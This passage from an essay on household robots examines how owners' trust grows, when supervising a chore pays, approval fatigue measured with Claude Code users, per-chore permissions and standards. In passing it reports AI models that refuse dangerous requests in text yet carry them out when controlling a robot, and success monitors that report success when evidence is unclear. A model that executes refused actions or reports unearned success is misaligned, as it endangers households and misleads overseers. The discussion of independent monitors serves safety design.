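In the model, enough successes will always restore trust, but at home the owner may stop using the robot before it has had enough of them. Suppose she lets it carry glasses only while her trust is at least 0.8. The broken glass lowers her trust to 0.77, so she stops asking, and the robot never makes the 60 safe trips that would have changed her mind. The drone experiment could not show this because its participants had to complete all 100 trials.

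The model also doesn't easily account for the effects of expecting too much. In the model, if two owners see the same successes and failures, give them the same weights and begin equally sure of their opinions, the one who starts with more trust will always have more. In Switzerland, the people who later rejected the Roomba had the best impression of it before they used it, but their average rating over the whole study was 3.8 out of 7, compared with 6.2 among those who adopted it. These ratings measure general opinion, and the two groups had different experiences with the robot, but the reversal fits the idea that high hopes lead to disappointment.

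A household needs a separate set of totals for each person. In the example, a husband who saw only the 20 safe trips would have a trust of 0.92, while his wife, who saw only the broken glass, would have a trust of 0.36. Neither has made a mistake, and they could resolve much of the disagreement by telling each other what they saw. *TIP* (2023) models how trust spreads in teams of several people and several robots. A general-purpose robot would also need separate totals for each chore, somehow linked because trust spreads between similar tasks.

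Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's ability never changes and its results are immediately clear. The second assumption fails in their own example of a household robot, which reminds an older person of a medical appointment. She learns only at the doctor's office that the doctor had rescheduled it. Until then, the reminder would have counted as a success in the model.

The assumption of constant ability is a bigger problem for robots that receive updates. Suppose a robot has folded ten shirts well and ruined ten, which leaves the owner in the example with a trust of 0.21. If an update then makes it perfect, her trust rises only to 0.40 after 20 flawless shirts. The assumption is more dangerous when an update makes a robot worse. If a robot has carried 200 glasses safely and an update then makes it drop every second one, her trust is still 0.89 after five breakages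 in ten trips, though a real owner would surely react faster.

A better model would give old evidence less weight. Vinanzi and colleagues describe one in which past trust fades with time, but it fades at the same rate every month, even though an update can change a robot overnight. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* concludes from longer studies that keeping people's trust requires consistent behaviour and openness about updates.

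### Goodwill and attachment

Guo and Yang's model does not include affection. It makes the same prediction for someone who has named her robot and someone who finds it ugly, if they start from the same values and weigh the robot's results alike. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) try to account for affection with "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that builds up between a person and a robot. Good experiences add to it and bad ones reduce it. A person with plenty of goodwill should lose little trust after a failure that would badly shake someone with little goodwill.

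The idea comes partly from John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked the running total of positive minus negative expressions during conversations. Couples who kept a surplus of positive expressions tended to do better. In de Visser and colleagues' theory, a robot can therefore build goodwill through pleasant or considerate behaviour, such as a joke or an apology, as well as through good work. The Beta model counts only task performance, such as whether the robot breaks a glass.

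The theory also covers trust that is too high. A robot can "dampen" trust by warning of a likely failure, for example by telling its owner that it is unsure about carrying the thin wine glasses, so that she can choose to carry them herself. But if it keeps warning her and nothing goes wrong, she may trust it too little. De Visser and colleagues see the greatest need for trust repair after an unexpected failure. Judging by the most hopeful Swiss households, an honest warning on the first day might do more good than an apology in the second week, but nobody has compared the two in homes.

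De Visser and colleagues offer ten propositions for others to test and say that their theory is not ready to be turned into a computer model. They leave open how to measure trust, and they developed the theory with future robots in mind, ones with human-like social abilities.

The home studies give the theory mixed support. As the theory predicts, Roomba enthusiasts were fond of their robots and patient with them. The Swiss woman who worried that her robot would lack attention was also fond of it, but she stopped using it. The Atlanta household that gave up after five months of breakdowns might have run out of goodwill, but the Beta model would also predict falling trust after so many failures. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare households whose robots had failed equally often and see whether the fonder owners kept using theirs longer.

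De Visser and colleagues propose that people with more goodwill towards a robot will rely less on formal rules, such as requiring it to ask permission before its next task. Relaxing the rules makes sense if the goodwill comes from good work. But if the proposition is true, it would be worrying in a home. A family charmed by its robot's conversation might stop requiring it to ask before using the stove, even though it had become no better at cooking.

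## How closely a household should supervise a general-purpose robot

A family that no longer makes its robot ask before using the stove can still supervise it by watching it work, interrupting it or checking the result afterwards. But all supervision takes time, which is what most people buy a robot to save. A household can't supervise every chore closely and still gain much from the robot, so it has to decide which chores most need its attention.

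### When watching pays

Watching a robot do a chore is worth the time if

$$p \times L \times e > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the robot fails in one run, $L$ is the loss if it does, $e$ is the share of failures that a watcher would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of watching. The left-hand side is the average loss that watching prevents per run.

The table applies the rule to two chores for an owner who values her time at 18 dollars an hour. All the numbers are invented.

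| | Putting away plates | Cooking on the stove |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A broken plate | A kitchen fire |
| Chance per run | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss | 10 dollars | 200,000 dollars |
| Share of failures that watching prevents | 50% | 90% |
| Average loss prevented per run | 10 cents | 18 dollars |
| Cost of watching | 3 dollars (10 minutes) | 9 dollars (30 minutes) |
| Worth watching? | No | Yes |

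This robot breaks plates 200 times as often as it starts fires, but only its cooking is worth watching. Standing by the cupboard would be worthwhile only if the owner expected the robot to break a plate in at least 60% of runs.

Quicker kinds of oversight can change the answer. Suppose most fires start because the robot leaves a burner on, so a 20-second look at the stove afterwards would prevent 60% of them. That look takes 10 cents of her time and prevents an average loss of 12 dollars. Watching the whole session as well would prevent another 30% of fires, worth 6 dollars, but would take 9 dollars of her time. She should then check the stove and skip the watching, unless she values the loss from a fire at more than 300,000 dollars, as she might well do if people are asleep upstairs.

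The rule is only approximate. Any figure for the loss is partly a judgement, since a fire can kill someone and the plate may have been her grandmother's. The chance of a fire matters just as much. If it were 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, watching would prevent a loss of only 6 dollars per session and would no longer be worth her time, even if the cheaper check were unavailable. The rule also leaves out what she learns by watching, which can make the first few runs of a new chore worth watching even when little can go wrong.

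### What months of use can teach

To apply the rule, the owner needs to know how often her robot fails, and her main evidence is its record in her home. After $n$ runs without a failure, the formula used earlier for Temi's reminders gives an upper limit of roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is too high when there are only a few runs, so the table uses the exact formula. It shows what an owner can conclude after six months without a single failure.

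| How often the robot does the chore | Runs in six months | Highest failure rate she can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 180 | 1.7% |
| Weekly | 26 | 11% |
| Monthly | 6 | 39% |
| Twice a year | 1 | 95% |

A record of 180 good runs is more than enough for the plates but almost useless for the stove. In the example, watching is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a fire falls below 1 in 20,000. To establish that from her own kitchen, she would need about 60,000 sessions without a fire, or 164 years of cooking once a day. Even a very dangerous robot, one that started a fire once in 1,000 sessions, would have an 84% chance of getting through half a year, or 180 sessions, without a fire.

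Everyday experience therefore calibrates trust for frequent small failures but not for rare serious ones. Trust rises anyway, which is dangerous. In the Beta model, cooking dinner safely raises the owner's trust as much as putting away a plate safely, even though she learns almost nothing about the risk of fire from one safe dinner. An update can also change how the robot behaves, so that its past record is no longer a reliable guide.

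A household can learn somewhat faster from near misses than from accidents, because near misses are more common. If a robot leaves a tea towel beside a hot burner three times in six months without starting a fire, the household still has a good reason to keep it away from the stove. But people will see near misses only if they are there or the robot records them.

### How supervision slackens

Even an owner who has decided to watch the robot may not keep it up. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring a machine less carefully than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This is normal in a home. An owner who lets the robot cook will probably use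 the time to help with homework or answer messages, even if she stays in the kitchen.

Nobody seems to have measured how supervision of robots changes across thousands of homes, but the AI company Anthropic has measured how people supervise Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software, as they gain experience. At the time, the agent asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Users reached the higher figure after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches in which the agent works on its own), compared with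 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. The experienced users are also the people who kept using the agent, and as in the Karotz study, they may have been more favourable from the start.

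Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that directly tested whether people notice a dangerous action. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. Once per session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

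The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. But ordinary users also approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

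The watching rule can give the wrong answer when the owner is inattentive. Suppose the owner at the stove became as inattentive as the testers and prevented 13.6% of fires instead of 90%. Half an hour of watching would then cost 9 dollars but prevent an average loss of only 2.72 dollars. Under the rule she should stop watching, even though the robot is as dangerous as before. The better conclusion is that the stove needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on her attention, or that the robot should not use the stove.

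### How far coding agents resemble household robots

People who use coding agents or household robots hand over tasks, see mostly successes and have to decide whether close supervision is still worth the trouble. The main difference is what happens after a mistake. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, Grid Robotics' paper from November 2026, points out that a coding agent can restore an earlier version of its files, check its work with automatic tests and pause for as long as necessary. A robot cannot restore a broken glass and has to judge its work from partial views of the room, and a pan keeps heating while the robot decides what to do.

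Interrupting a robot is also harder. The paper distinguishes between the request to cancel an action, the robot's acceptance of that request, and the end of the movement, because a robot may still be moving after it receives the request. Stopping immediately may not be the safest response if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

On the other hand, some dangers are easier to see at home. Most people would notice a robot about to knock over a glass, while a dangerous computer command may look much like a safe one. But other household mistakes, such as setting the washing machine to 60 degrees with a wool jumper inside, are no more obvious than bad code.

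Household robot owners will probably tend to stop approving each step, as programmers do, since they have even more to distract them. It is less certain that experienced owners will interrupt more, because interrupting well requires some idea of what the robot is about to do, which Hobbit's users often lacked.

### Permissions for each chore

Households already tend to trust a robot with some chores and not others, and formal permissions could make those decisions explicit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision instead of an inevitable result of its growing capability. Similarly, an owner whose robot learns to cook can still decide whether to let it.

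A household might begin with permissions like these:

| Permission | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | Putting toys in a basket | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse |
| Work alone, with a check afterwards | Loading the dishwasher | A quick look finds most mistakes before the machine starts |
| Work only while an adult watches | Ironing | A watcher can prevent most of the damage |
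| Not allowed | Cooking on a stove without an automatic shut-off | The loss is too great, and attention is unreliable |

Permissions also need to specify how large a job the robot may take on. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes four levels of delegated work, using breakfast as an example. At the first level, the robot performs a single action, such as picking up a cup. At the second, it completes a task, such as making and serving coffee. At the third, it coordinates several tasks to prepare breakfast for four. At the fourth, it takes responsibility for breakfast every day, fitting it around the family's schedules and preferences.

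According to the paper, current robots can perform single actions and whole tasks, but have only begun to coordinate several tasks. Its evidence of such coordination includes a demonstration by the company Dyna Robotics of an hour of work in a laundry room. According to Grid Robotics, no robot is known to have held a lasting role in an unstructured environment without people stepping in to repair things.

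Permission for one level of autonomy should not automatically include the next. An owner who asks for coffee knows when the robot will handle boiling water and can choose to be there. If she puts it in charge of breakfast, it might turn on the stove while everyone is asleep. Even if it made each dish as safely as before, she could no longer decide whether to watch.

### Widening permission after a good record

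The owner can use the watching rule to decide how long a trial period should last. Watching stops paying when the failure rate falls below $c/(Le)$, and she can be reasonably confident that it has after about

$$n \approx \frac{3Le}{c}$$

runs without a failure. Suppose that a scorched shirt would cost her 40 dollars, that watching the robot iron one takes 3 dollars of her time and that she would prevent 75% of the damage. She should watch about 30 shirts. If the robot scorched one of them, she would need about 46 runs in all, with no further failures, to reach the same confidence. For the stove, the formula gives the 60,000 sessions mentioned earlier, so no realistic trial at home could justify leaving the robot alone with it.

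The count should exclude runs that a remote operator steered and runs from before a relevant update. Most owners won't keep this record by hand, so the robot's app would have to keep it.

Experience with coding agents suggests that permissions also tend to become too broad. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A tired owner could do the same by letting her robot "use the kitchen", which includes the knives and the stove. Permission for specific chores is safer than permission for whole rooms, but she'll be tempted to broaden it if the robot keeps asking.

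### Asking before acts that can't be undone

A robot could also ask for confirmation only when a mistake would be permanent, for example before it throws something away or puts clothes in a hot wash. Such requests would be rare in software, where Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, though its own model did the classifying. The share is probably higher in a home, because cutting, cooking and washing all change things for good, but nobody seems to have measured it.

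Keeping requests rare should help people pay attention, but perhaps not enough, since even early in a session the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. What the robot asks may matter more. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans over preferences rather than danger, but the rejections show that they were considering the plans. A robot could likewise show its owner a list before it starts the laundry, with the wool jumper and the temperature on the same line, instead of asking about each garment at the machine.

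This safeguard also depends on the robot recognising when to ask. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, but Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The evidence on robots is weaker. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test in which the best AI model recognised only 43% of the questions it could not answer from what it had observed, while people recognised 91%. A robot with the same weakness could mistake a child's drawing for rubbish and throw it away without asking.

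### A monitor outside the robot's main model

The coding experiment is strong evidence for automatic safeguards. The check and the human testers faced the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and the check blocked 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. But Simon Willison, a programmer who agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

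A robot especially needs a separate monitor because a model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still carry them out. In a study that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, six leading models refused 72% of requests made in text but only 18% when they controlled a real robot. The paper recommends safety checks before each action, with limits on force and speed in the robot's low-level controls. An emergency stop would then work even if the main model failed.

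Monitors that judge whether a chore has gone well are less dependable. They tend to report success when the evidence is unclear. By one estimate in the paper, a failure detector that stops and resets the robot does more harm than good if it raises false alarms in more than 2% to 3.3% of cases. A device with a simpler job may serve a household better. For example, a stove that turns itself off when a pan overheats works without any information about the recipe, and it protects the family whether a person or the robot made the mistake.

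Households could also borrow a rule from Claude Code, which goes back to asking the user for approval if an automatic check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. A robot could likewise call its owner after its monitor has stopped it three times during one chore, instead of trying a fourth time.

### Failure rates for each chore

An owner could shorten her trials if makers published how often their robots fail at each chore. Such figures are currently hard to compare. The robot company Sunday reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, while Figure's robot completed its towel test 62% of the time. Sunday's robot may be far better, or the two companies may have counted success differently.

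The same problem occurs with a single model. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, published success rates for GPT-6 Astra on one set of 42 simulated tasks range from 22% to 85%, depending on the software around the model and the test conditions. The paper describes a reasonable minimum for tests on real robots, with a fixed time limit, an operator at the emergency stop, and a person who judges success from the physical result rather than the robot's own report.

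An international standard, *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use*, already describes how to test robots that work on indoor floors. It could make results more comparable, but it sets no minimum performance, so an owner would still have to judge which results are good enough. Even a fair average may not apply to her home if her towels are thicker or her kitchen is darker than those in the test. She would still need to try the robot at home, but she could use published rates to decide which chores to try and which kinds of failure to watch for.

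### Children and guests

A robot may hurt someone other than the person who sets its permissions. A parent may accept the risk from a moving arm because she knows to keep clear of it, but a two-year-old doesn't. Permission for a chore should therefore depend on who is in the room. For example, the robot might be allowed to iron only when no small child can reach the board. Children should also not be able to widen the robot's permissions or change its schedules.

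Guests need some control over the robot, though less than the family. Anyone in the house should be able to stop it without an account or a password. Guests should also be able to tell when it is recording. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends visible indicators of what a system senses and who can see the data, which would help guests as much as residents.

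These rules are based more on common sense than on testing. They also depend on the robot telling children from adults and noticing when a child enters the room. If it often gets this wrong, the family would have to keep children out of the room while it works, which is itself a form of supervision.

### Whether a supervised robot saves any work

For some chores, a robot that needs watching saves no work. Figure allowed its robot up to three minutes per towel, so watching it fold four could take 12 minutes, and most people could fold them faster themselves. Directing every step keeps people in control, but they have to give instructions continuously, which can be inefficient and adds to their mental load, according to Liu and colleagues' review of earlier research.

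Doing something else while supervising a robot makes the supervision less effective, because divided attention leads to complacency. An owner who reads while the robot irons gives up less of her time, but she'll probably prevent fewer scorched shirts.

The objection is weaker against other kinds of oversight. Looking into the dishwasher before it starts takes a few seconds, and watching 30 shirts is a temporary burden if the robot then irons alone for years. But if important updates arrive every month and she irons once a week, she would never finish the trial and would be better off ironing the shirts herself or accepting the risk on cheap ones. The objection also assumes she could do the chore. Someone who can't lift a wet duvet may be glad to watch a robot do it, even if it takes an hour.

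The objection is most convincing for rare, grave dangers such as a stove fire, because a household can't gather enough evidence to stop watching and can't stay alert for years. That is a good argument for making the manufacturer responsible for such risks. A manufacturer with 1,000 robots that each cook once a day would collect 60,000 sessions in 60 days, more than one family could in a lifetime. It could also change the design after the first near miss, before anyone had a fire.

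Pooling records has limits, because the robots would have to run comparable software, and a fire in one old kitchen might have a cause that the other 999 kitchens lack. Makers would also have reasons to play down bad results, so families would need an outside body to check the records, and possibly a law requiring makers to keep collecting them after the sale. The EU's AI Act imposes duties of this kind for higher-risk systems and also requires human oversight, according to the review of robots in aged care.

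### What safety rules require now

The current international safety standard for general-purpose household robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014). It sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and user information, and covers "mobile servant robots", the category closest to a robot that does chores. In a consumer guide, BSI, the British standards body, lists falls, collisions and wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards, and calls for clearly marked controls and safety warnings. The standard is voluntary, but EU machinery law is binding. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires makers to assess a machine's risks, reduce them through design and protective devices before relying on warnings, and provide instructions. Regulation 2023/1230 is due to replace the directive in January 2027, and Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* lists both laws as related to the standard's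 coming revision.

That revision, ISO's *Robotics*, had reached its final draft by June 2026. It will cover service robots more broadly and address physical contact between robots and people. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment, but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues this is a serious gap. A separate draft standard, VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), addresses the foreseeable hazards of household robots and was open to objections until July 2026.

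A robot can meet a safety standard without its owner knowing how often it leaves a burner on. Until manufacturers publish such figures and an independent party checks them, owners have good reason to keep the robot away from the stove, or at least to install an automatic shut-off.
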